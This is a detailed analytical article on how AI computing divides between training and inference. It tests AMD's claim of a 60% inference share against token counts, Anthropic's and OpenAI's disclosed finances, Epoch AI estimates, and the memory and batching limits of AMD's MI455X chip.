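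Both utilization figures are assumptions. The lower one could be realistic, because a chip generating an answer one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Chips also sit idle when few people are using the service.

To turn this into a share, we also need the size of the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI counted 27,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 21,000 of its GB300 chips at the end of 2025. These racks could reach about 42 zettaflops with 4-bit numbers, for which chips are fastest. Epoch estimated that they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 105 zettaflops. Su gave a similar figure at CES, of more than 100 zettaflops. The MI455X reaches 40 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, so the world's stock was equivalent to about 2.6 million MI455Xs.

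| Assumptions | MI455Xs needed | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 35 quadrillion tokens a month, 100 billion active parameters, 30% utilization | 450,000 | 17% |
| The same, with 3% utilization | 4.5 million | 170% |
| The same as the first row, with 32 billion active parameters | 144,000 | 5% |
| The same as the first row, with 11 quadrillion tokens | 141,000 | 5% |
| The same as the first row, with 90% of tokens from the cache | 45,000 | 2% |

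The estimates range from 2% of the world's AI computing to more than 100%. Inference would reach 60% if utilization were about 9% and the other assumptions stayed as in the first row. That utilization is plausible, but so are many others, and nobody outside the largest AI companies knows the average size of the models people use.

Epoch AI's more detailed calculation gives a lower share. Epoch adjusted its model to match real tests of Nvidia chips running Kimi models, and accounted for memory speed as well as arithmetic speed. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the GB200 and GB300 chips could together produce 20 billion output tokens a second. Including input, they could handle 180 billion tokens a second, more than 13 times Exponential View's world total. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, they could handle about 65 billion tokens a second, nearly five times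 that total. On these figures, serving everyone with Kimi K2.6 would take between 3% and 8% of the world's AI computing.

Actual inference surely takes more computing than that. Epoch assumes that the chips process full batches of requests around the clock, which no service manages. Epoch also thinks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. And AI chips do some inference that isn't included in counts of language models' tokens, such as choosing which advertisements to show. But these factors would have to multiply the estimated computing by between 7 and 20 to bring inference up to 60%. The token counts are therefore consistent with Su's figure but give little reason to prefer it to a lower one.

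### What the growth in tokens implies

Counting errors affect the growth rate less if they stay the same from year to year. AMD's slide showed inference at 40% of AI computing in 2024 and 60% in 2026. If the world's capacity kept growing about 4.6-fold a year, as it did on Su's CES figures, it rose about 21-fold over those two years. Computing used for inference would then have risen about 32-fold, compared with 158-fold for tokens.

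If each token needed as much computing in 2026 as in 2024, inference would require three times the world's computing capacity. Computing per token must therefore have fallen by at least two-thirds, through caching, smaller models and better software. If it fell by 80%, inference's share is 60%, as Su said, but if it fell by 90%, the share is 30% and training's share has grown since 2024.

We can't tell from prices which of these is right. The Business Engineer reports that the price per token for a given level of model ability fell about 90% in 18 months, but many users moved to more capable models, which cost more to run. It also reports that each 10% price cut leads customers to use 12% to 18% more tokens, so some of the 158-fold rise happened because tokens were getting easier to produce.

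The rise in tokens is strong evidence that demand for inference is growing quickly, but it is as consistent with inference being 30% of accelerator demand as with 60%. Distinguishing between the two requires the developers' own records of what their chips are doing.

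## How do AI developers divide their computing between building models and serving them?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has partly disclosed how it divides its computing because it plans to sell shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. US law requires companies to describe their finances first. Anthropic filed the first version of its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 2 with results for July through September.

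Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Its revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, puts Anthropic's computing costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

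These totals cover everything Anthropic does with its computers, so they don't show what it costs to serve customers. Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and most of that went to research and development (R&D), according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third went to serving customers, though that fraction is an estimate, and Su's 60% is nearly twice as high.

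A third of $8.9 billion is about $3 billion, or 18 cents for every dollar of revenue Anthropic earned in those months. If serving cost the same per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, it made up at most 31% of the computing bill. For serving to reach 60%, Anthropic would have had to spend $5.9 billion on it, or 35 cents per dollar of revenue.

Serving may well have become more expensive. Anthropic told investors that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts. If all of that capacity served customers and none of the rest did, serving would have been 51% of the computing bill. Price cuts matter less. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and adjusting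 for that raises the 31% by only about one percentage point.

### OpenAI's accounts

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. By that estimate, inference was 26% of the total, while AMD's slide shows 40% worldwide for the same year.

Epoch's figures cover rented computing, because OpenAI owned very little, and they include experiments as well as the training of released models. They come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the figures for the last three months of the year are projections. The reports gave $1 billion for research computing after OpenAI had spread the cost over "multiple years," so Epoch assumed two years and doubled the figure. Without that adjustment, inference's share would be 31%.

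The largest omission is Microsoft's cost of running OpenAI's models, which it licenses for its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. Epoch thinks this cost was significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's own inference cost. If the two were equal, inference would have made up 42% of all the computing spent on OpenAI's models, close to AMD's figure.

The journalist Ed Zitron and the Financial Times made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), the company spent about $34 billion, including roughly $19 billion on R&D and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. The R&D figure covers researchers as well as computers, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of inference.

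OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, allow a rough estimate. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Microsoft received close to half of the $34 billion, or about $17 billion. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D computing that year. If the Microsoft payments covered all of OpenAI's computing and nothing else, about $8 billion, or 47%, was left for inference, close to the even split on AMD's slide. But some of the money may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. If that share was a fifth of the $13 billion OpenAI earned, inference falls to about 38% of computing spending.

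Free ChatGPT users also complicate the split. In March 2026, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) raised their estimate of OpenAI's inference costs in *Can AI companies become profitable?* and lowered their estimate of its sales and marketing costs, which had included running models for free users. An investor may reasonably treat free service as advertising, but it still uses chips for inference, so counting only the cost of serving paying customers understates inference's share.

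OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly three times its 2025 payments to Microsoft. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* likewise reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, and Anthropic's fourfold. Neither rate shows how the spending is divided between building models and serving them.

### Comparing the developers

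Epoch AI has also estimated the 2025 split for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer and period | Building models | Serving them | Serving's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $8 billion | 47% | Calculated above |
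| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | under 33% | Downing |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Epoch AI |

None of them reaches 60%. The two Chinese companies have the lowest shares, probably because they had few paying users at the time. Z.ai's revenue was only $27 million in the six months covered.

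Anthropic's inference share also appears to have moved in the opposite direction to Su's claim, falling from 40% to less than a third, while AMD's slide shows the global share rising from 50% to 60%. Part of that fall may come from how Epoch made its estimate. Epoch took a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue and treated the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as inference computing. That figure is probably too high, because a company's cost of revenue usually includes other things, such as customer support.

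The 2025 total is easier to trust because it fits a smooth rise in spending. Epoch's two figures add up to $6.8 billion. Subtracting Sacra's figure for the first nine months leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, and Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

A real fall in serving's share of computing would also be easy to explain. In an interview summarized in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company's software can move capacity between model development, staff and customers. He said Anthropic will not cut development below a set minimum, even when this makes customers harder to serve. Anthropic also plans its purchases for the high end of its demand forecasts. If customers use less than planned, researchers can use the rest.

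### Work that could count as either

The accounts divide computing between R&D and serving, while Su divided it between training and inference. R&D includes a lot of inference, in which the chips run a model without changing it.

R&D computing includes much more than training the models that reach the public. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these ranges gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. The rest went mostly to experiments, and also to other models. Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a minority of R&D computing at MiniMax and Z.ai. Counting GPT-4.5's final run as OpenAI's only training, at $1.2 billion, would raise inference's share of the total from 26%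 to 60%.

Reinforcement learning is the most important borderline case, because chips do much the same work when a model generates practice attempts as when it answers users.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, including $4.5 billion on serving customers and $3 billion on reinforcement learning. Suppose also that half of the $3 billion goes to generating attempts and half to learning from them. An even split is plausible because learning from attempts takes up to three times as many operations per token as generating them, but may use three times as much of the chips' capacity.

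| Use of the computing | Cost | What the chips do |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $4.5 billion | Run a model |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | $1.5 billion | Run a model |
| Learning from those attempts | $1.5 billion | Adjust a model |
| First-stage training and experiments | $1.5 billion | Adjust a model |
| Writing synthetic data | $0.4 billion | Run a model |
| Staff use | $0.4 billion | Run a model |
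| Evaluating models | $0.2 billion | Run a model |

Inference is 45% of this budget if only serving customers counts, 60% if the attempts in reinforcement learning also count, and 70% if the last three rows count as well.

Those three rows are borderline for different reasons. Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Writing it doesn't change the first model, so it counts as inference by the usual definition, but the developer does it only because there is another model to train. Evaluations test a model's abilities and safety. Testing a finished model resembles ordinary inference, while testing one halfway through training is more like part of the experiment.

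Computing used by a developer's own staff is the hardest to classify. When a bank's programmers use Claude to write code, the computing clearly counts as inference. Anthropic's programmers may use Claude the same way, but to write the software that trains the next Claude. Rao said Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes more than 90% of the company's code. He also said Anthropic could earn billions of dollars more if it sold the computing its staff use.

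Those billions are lost revenue, and the computing itself costs much less. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year at the end of March 2026, so if staff use about $3 billion worth a year at customer prices, they use about a tenth as much computing as customers do. That would add only about three percentage points to the inference share of Anthropic's computing, though staff use could grow. Rijo reports that, according to the November filing, Anthropic may "imminently" reach the point its safety policy describes as dramatically faster progress due to AI. Getting there would presumably involve many more agents working for Anthropic's own researchers.

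If a third of Anthropic's computing served customers in the first half of 2026, inference would reach 60% only if another 27% of the total went to running models for other purposes. That is 40% of the computing not used to serve customers, compared with 45% in the invented budget above. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning could plausibly reach 40%, but the filing's split between R&D and customers doesn't show whether Anthropic does.

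AMD would have a sensible reason to count any running of a model as inference, because its engineers have to design chips for the computation, whatever its purpose. Su said in July that the world was using more computing to run models than to train them, which is consistent with either way of counting.

### The companies that buy the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so their accounts record rent, while the accelerator market consists of chip purchases. Rent also covers buildings, electricity and the provider's profit. Epoch estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership of a one-gigawatt data center.

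Price differences can also make inference's share of spending differ from its share of computing. Anthropic's short-term contracts accounted for half of its third-quarter bill but provided less than half of its computing. If Anthropic used that expensive capacity mainly to serve customers, inference made up a larger share of its spending than of its computing.

Sometimes the chip buyer does no AI work. Dina reports that several banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, in a deal worth $63 billion. Sales records for those chips will list a leasing company as the buyer rather than an AI developer.

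The large cloud companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are harder to classify than the developers because they run AI in their own products, develop their own models, and rent computing capacity to others. A cloud company might describe all its rented capacity as serving customers, even if some customers use it for training. For example, Anthropic has committed to spending about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and any of that capacity it uses to train models should count as training, not inference.

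In 2024, OpenAI rented Microsoft's data centers for research, training and inference, while Microsoft used its own capacity to run OpenAI's models in Copilot and for its cloud customers. Microsoft's rental business therefore depended partly on OpenAI's research plans. Microsoft's own use of the licensed models was nearly all inference, because OpenAI had already paid to train them.

Google and Meta have large AI businesses outside their model laboratories, including search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had computing power equivalent to 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Epoch doesn't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI applications. It has the same difficulty with Meta. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these estimates cover the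 computing each developer uses for both R&D and inference, whoever owns it, so they don't show how much goes to each.

Amazon rents chips of its own design, called Trainium, to Anthropic, which has agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Rao's description of moving chips between uses applies here too, so Anthropic could use this capacity mostly for research one month and mostly to serve customers a few months later.

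### Can the market differ from its best-known customers?

Inference could make up 60% of the world's AI computing even if the leading developers use most of theirs for R&D. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably use less than half of the total. Everyone else would have to use more than 60% of their computing for inference.

| Leading developers' share of the world's AI computing | Inference share of their computing | Inference share everyone else would need |
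|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 69% |
| 40% | 40% | 73% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 33% | 87% |

An inference share of about 70% for everyone else is believable. A bank or a hospital that rents accelerators usually wants to use a model that someone else has trained. Google's search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot also take far more computing to run than to train. But "everyone else" includes many smaller developers, and MiniMax and Z.ai were even more devoted to R&D than OpenAI or Anthropic. It also includes companies that train models for advertising, self-driving cars and robots. An inference share of 87% would leave very little computing for R&D and training at all these companies.

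If RL attempts and other internal model-running count as R&D, 60% for 2026 is possible but looks somewhat high. The figure is much easier to reconcile with the accounts if AMD counts everything that involves running a model as inference, because the leading developers could then be near 60% themselves. That would make Su's claim a weaker one about customers, though, since part of the "inference" would be developers building their next models.

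The balance between the two groups is also changing. According to Epoch, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster than OpenAI. If the leading developers began a year with 40% of the world's AI computing and grew fourfold while the total tripled, they would end the year with 53%. If they still used 40% of their computing for inference and everyone else still used 73%, the world's inference share would fall from 60% to about 56%.

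## What would keep the share near 60 percent, and what would move it?

After 2026, inference's share of AI computing depends on how fast inference grows compared with training. At a 60/40 split, the world uses 1.5 units of computing for inference for every unit it uses for training. If inference grows at a rate g each year and training at a rate h, then after n years

inference ÷ training = 1.5 × ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))^n

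The formula works for computing or spending, as long as both growth rates use the same measure. If inference and training grow equally fast, whether by 20% a year or 200%, inference's share stays at 60%.

| Inference growth a year | Training growth a year | Ratio in 2030 | Inference share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 80% | 40% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 54% |
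| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 35% |

Several research firms have forecast the split, and all expect inference's share to grow, but their dates for when it overtakes training differ by almost a decade. The Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts the crossover in 2025, when inference took 58.6% of spending. It forecasts that spending on inference will grow about 36% a year and spending on training about 21%. But the market it covers was worth only $39 billion in 2025, about a fifth of what AMD says buyers spent on accelerators.

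McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will overtake training by 2030 and make up more than half of AI computing. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) puts the crossover in 2033. It forecasts that inference will use over 45 gigawatts in 2035 and training over 35, which would make inference roughly 56% of the total. The firms are probably counting different things, so we can't tell from their forecasts whether AMD's 60% figure for inference will last.

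### Why training and inference might stay in balance

A developer can improve a model's answers by training it more or by using more computing for each answer. The extra computing can let the model reason for longer, or try a problem several times so that a program can pick the best attempt. The developer can therefore reach the same quality with less of one and more of the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this trade-off should keep the amounts of computing used for training and inference similar.

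Epoch first assumes that ten times as much training lets a developer serve the same users equally well with a tenth of the inference. Suppose the developer uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. Raising training to 10 units cuts inference to 10, so the total falls from 101 to 20. Doubling training to 20 units would cut inference to 5 but raise the total to 25. The total is therefore lowest when training and inference use equal amounts of computing.

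The exchange rate between training and inference may be different. If multiplying training computing by 10^β divides inference computing by 10^α, the plan that uses the least total computing gives inference a fraction β/(α + β) of it. Let T be the computing for training and I the computing for inference. A small step toward more training adds computing proportional to βT and saves computing proportional to αI. At the minimum, βT = αI, because otherwise the developer could save computing by shifting some between training and inference.

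In Epoch's second example, ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, so inference should get one-third of the total. A developer with 300 units of compute, split equally, could raise training by 26%, cut inference by 37% and need only 283 units. If it had started with 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same percentage changes would have raised the total to 315.

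For a 60% inference share to minimize total compute, a 1% increase in training compute has to reduce inference compute by two-thirds of 1%. Epoch took its figures for this tradeoff from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which estimated the range over which developers could use each technique to trade one kind of compute for the other. Putting those ranges into the formula gives a different share for each technique.

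| Technique | Factor in training | Factor in inference | Implied inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 | 5 | 63% |
| Searching ahead in games | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10 | 28 | 41% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 33% |

These are averages over the whole range of each technique, while the formula requires the exchange rate at a developer's current position. Still, an inference share of either 60% or 40% fits the argument easily. Epoch concludes only that neither use should exceed the other by a factor of ten or more, which allows any inference share from about 9% to 91%.

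The argument is more useful for showing how growth affects inference's share. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of computing for training and 10 for inference, then gets ten times as many users, which raises inference to 100 units. At the one-to-one exchange rate, the developer minimizes total computing by training the next model with 3.2 times as much and cutting the computing per answer by the same factor, which leaves both at about 32 units. More use therefore raises inference's share at first, but it also makes extra training worthwhile, which brings the share back down.

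This works only while developers can still exchange training for inference. Epoch thinks its conclusion is most likely to fail if developers have already used every method of making answers cheaper, because inference could then keep growing until it dominates. Epoch also assumed that developers predict demand perfectly. It left out the limits that memory speed places on inference, and it ignored that computing bought later, as most inference is, costs less.

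Another problem is that the model assumes one company pays for both training and inference. A hospital that runs an open model pays only for inference, and the model's developer saves nothing when the hospital's computing bill falls. The developer may therefore train less than would minimize total cost. Competition increases training, because rival developers each train their own model for the same users.

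Epoch AI later added distillation to the list of techniques. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a more capable one. Like training a small model on more data, this moves computing from inference to training, while having a model write out its reasoning moves computing from training to inference.

### What could raise inference's share

Agents can work without anyone watching, so their use isn't limited by how many answers people can read in a day. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarized an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. That is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models, so it doesn't imply 2 billion agents doing long programming tasks. Stewart also reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

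The older industry expectation that Morgan recalled, of three or four times as much inference as training, rests on a similar idea: relatively few companies train large models, but almost any company might use one. If training grows 40% a year, inference would have to grow about 66% a year to reach three times training by 2030, or 79% to reach four times. The scenario in which inference grows 80% a year and training grows 40% would therefore roughly match the old expectation in 2030.

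Training smaller models for longer has a less certain effect on inference's share. It lowers the share at first, because these models take more computing to train and less to produce each answer. It raises the share only if the lower cost per answer leads people to use the models much more.

Policy could also move the share. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI and discusses how AI developers could agree to limit the pace of development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a developer that uses 66% of its computing to make models more capable. Under an agreement, that falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Inference's share would then rise sharply even if customer demand didn't grow, and the developer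 might order fewer chips.

### How fast is training growing?

AMD's claim that the computing used for training grows fivefold a year comes from a chart of individual models. The newest models named on AMD's slide, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, are from 2025. Kaplan gives a very different account of 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new standards of performance, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

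Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest models would have reached about 1.7×10^27 operations by November 2026, about 17 times the ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models.

AMD and Anthropic could both be right, because AMD's trend follows the largest models, while Kaplan wrote about most of Anthropic's models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's biggest models may have used more. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the gap because, as backslashN noted, Anthropic's figure includes it.

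Better algorithms explain much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from algorithms and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right about competitors, their models may still be following AMD's trend.

Cheaper training runs haven't reduced Anthropic's demand for computing. At 30% of their rated speed for 8-bit numbers, about 6,400 MI455Xs could do 10^26 operations in a month, and Anthropic buys far more computing than that. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Since most of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, a finished model's training run is a poor guide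 to how many chips its developer needs.

Total training also cannot grow fivefold a year for long. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued while training grew fivefold from 40% of the total, training would take up 61% in 2027 and 92% in 2028. Fivefold growth would be even harder to sustain from chip sales, which have grown about 2.5-fold a year in computing power since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

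Developers have good reasons to keep expanding reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first long stage of training. Radar Digital reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, but each comparison is between models from the same company. Reinforcement learning probably produced much of the improvement in both cases.

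More reinforcement learning lowers inference's share if AMD counts the model's practice attempts as training, but may raise it if AMD counts them as inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says the main uncertainty is whether developers will use this computing to give customers better answers or as part of more complex training inside the laboratory.

AI systems that do AI research could use a lot of computing too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven work took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D computing between July 13 and 20, 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they allocate their computing.

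R&D is about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing, so AI-driven research is 8% of the total. If that research grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same, serving customers would fall from 33% of the computing to 25%. But these figures cover one week at one company, which is weak evidence for a trend, and AMD may count some of this work as inference.

### Do cheaper tokens reduce the demand for chips?

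Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the number of tokens the world's chips could process for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each token needed about 43% less computing. Agents would have had to use 4.6 times as many tokens to keep the same share of the world's chips busy. Google's token count has been growing about that fast, at a little under fivefold a year.

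Prices have been falling for longer. *AI Inference vs Training Infrastructure* (2025), by the infrastructure vendor Introl, cites Stanford University's AI Index for a drop from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. Those figures are now old, but the decline has continued. Stewart reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any earlier transformative technology. AMD advertises a token cost up to 18 times lower on the MI455X than on its predecessor.

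Whether this helps or hurts AMD depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. If a 10% cut in the computing per token leads to less than 11% more tokens, inference needs fewer chips. The Business Engineer estimates that each 10% cut in price leads to 12% to 18% more tokens. If prices fall by the same percentage as computing per token, each 10% cut raises the total computing used for inference by 1% to 6%.

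That is a weak response compared with the growth of the industry. If it held for the whole 90% price drop that The Business Engineer reported over 18 months, customers would use 12 to 37 times as many tokens, and the computing for them would grow to between 1.2 and 3.7 times its current level. At Emberson's rate, the world's capacity grows about sixfold in the same time. If cheaper tokens were the only source of growth in inference, its share of the world's computing would fall, so new users and new kinds of work would have to supply the rest of the growth.

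Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) was more optimistic in April, saying total spending was still climbing because use was growing faster than costs were falling. It called this a Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. The largest cloud companies' expected investment of nearly $700 billion in 2026 fits that description, but the money also pays for training and for capacity they will use in later years.

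The effect of price on demand is hard to isolate because models improved and agents spread while tokens got cheaper. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter of 2026 despite its price cuts, which suggests strong demand, but its customers might have bought many of the extra tokens at the old prices. A better test would compare the use of similar models after a provider cut the price of only one of them.

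### Work that moves to PCs and phones

Inference on a laptop or phone doesn't need a data center accelerator. AMD also sells PC chips and promotes this use. Its July slides list privacy, reliability without a connection, and "free token" inference, meaning the PC's owner pays no fee per token.

Small models have become good enough for some of this work. AMD's slides list a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in March 2026, with a score of 81.7 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, from August 2025, scored 80.1. AMD says its most capable PCs can run models with 200 billion parameters, and it has announced a version that can run models with 300 billion.

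If a fifth of data center inference moved to people's own devices and nothing replaced it, inference's share of the remaining computing would fall from 60% to about 55%. The effect is likely to be smaller for now, because the short requests that are easiest to move occupy few accelerators. A laptop would be slow at a long agentic task and would have to stay switched on until it finished.

Companies can also save money without moving the work to PCs. AMD's IT department routed some requests to smaller models, which cut its costs by 43% compared with sending everything to the most advanced ones. The smaller models ran on servers with AMD's MI350P accelerators, so AMD still sold the chips.

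### If demand falls short

Morgan raised the possibility that AI companies build the capacity and the customers "don't come." Dina quoted a similar warning that paying for Anthropic's computing "requires revenue from end customers." Developers also have to pay for training out of that revenue or persuade investors to cover it, so a lasting shortfall would reduce both training and inference.

If customers used less computing than developers had planned for, inference's share would probably fall before AMD's sales did. Suppose a developer plans to use 60 units of computing for customers and 40 for research, but customers use only 45. If its researchers used all 15 spare units, as Anthropic's can, inference would drop to 45% of the computing while the developer kept every chip running. AMD's sales would suffer when the developer decided how many chips to order next.

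## What does inference demand of a chip, and what do the MI455X and Helios offer?

A chip that serves a language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decode. On one of its July slides, AMD labels prefill compute-intensive and decode memory-bandwidth-intensive, and eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* describes them similarly. A chip can therefore be very good at one stage and mediocre at the other.

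### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The MI455X holds a model's parameters in 432 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. The chip can read 23.3 terabytes a second from this memory and do up to 20,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

Suppose the chip runs a dense model, one that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for every token. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the model takes up 100 GB. The chip has to read all of it to write one token, which takes 4.3 milliseconds, and it can't start the next token until it has finished this one. A single user therefore gets at most 233 tokens a second. Each token also requires 200 billion operations, which the chip could finish in a hundredth of a millisecond, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time while the chip reads memory.

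In prefill, the chip already has all the tokens, so it can load each parameter once and use it for the whole prompt. A 30,000-token prompt takes 6,000 trillion operations. At the chip's rated speed, that is 0.3 seconds, about 70 times as long as loading the parameters. Arithmetic becomes the limit once the prompt exceeds about 430 tokens, so even the 500-token menu from the translation app would keep the arithmetic units busy.

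Storing the parameters as 4-bit numbers halves the data the chip must read and doubles its arithmetic speed. One user could then get 466 tokens a second, against an arithmetic limit of 200,000. Both figures double, so the ratio between them stays the same.

### Batching and the KV cache

Providers narrow the gap by batching, or running decode for many users together. The chip loads each parameter once and applies it to one token from each user. With about 430 users, the arithmetic takes as long as loading the parameters, so in principle the chip is fully used.

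The KV cache gets in the way. For every token in a conversation, the model stores a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant it is, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Each user has a different conversation, so batching doesn't share this data between them. The cache for one token takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model of this size might have 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At one byte per number, each token takes about 164 kilobytes. The parameters leave 332 GB of the MI455X's memory free, enough for about 2 million tokens. If 430 users share that space equally, each gets 4,700 tokens, or roughly 3,500 words.

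Even if the caches fit, the chip has to read all of them at every decode step. The table shows the most one MI455X could do at its rated memory speed.

| Users at once | Tokens of context each | Tokens a second each | Tokens a second in total | Share of the 100,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1,000 | 233 | 233 | 0.2% |
| 430 | 1,000 | 137 | 59,000 | 59% |
| 430 | 4,700 | 54 | 23,000 | 23% |
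| 67 | 30,000 | 54 | 3,600 | 4% |
| 10 | 200,000 | 54 | 540 | 0.5% |

So 430 users are necessary but not sufficient for full use of the chip, and with long contexts they don't fit. The last two rows are realistic for agents. NVIDIA (2026) describes 230 agent sessions from a new industry benchmark, in which the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th response.

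Developers have found ways around part of this. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, compresses its cache to about 35 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. With a cache that small, the chip in the last row could serve 47 users instead of 10. Another method, multi-token prediction, uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so one pass through memory can yield more than one token.

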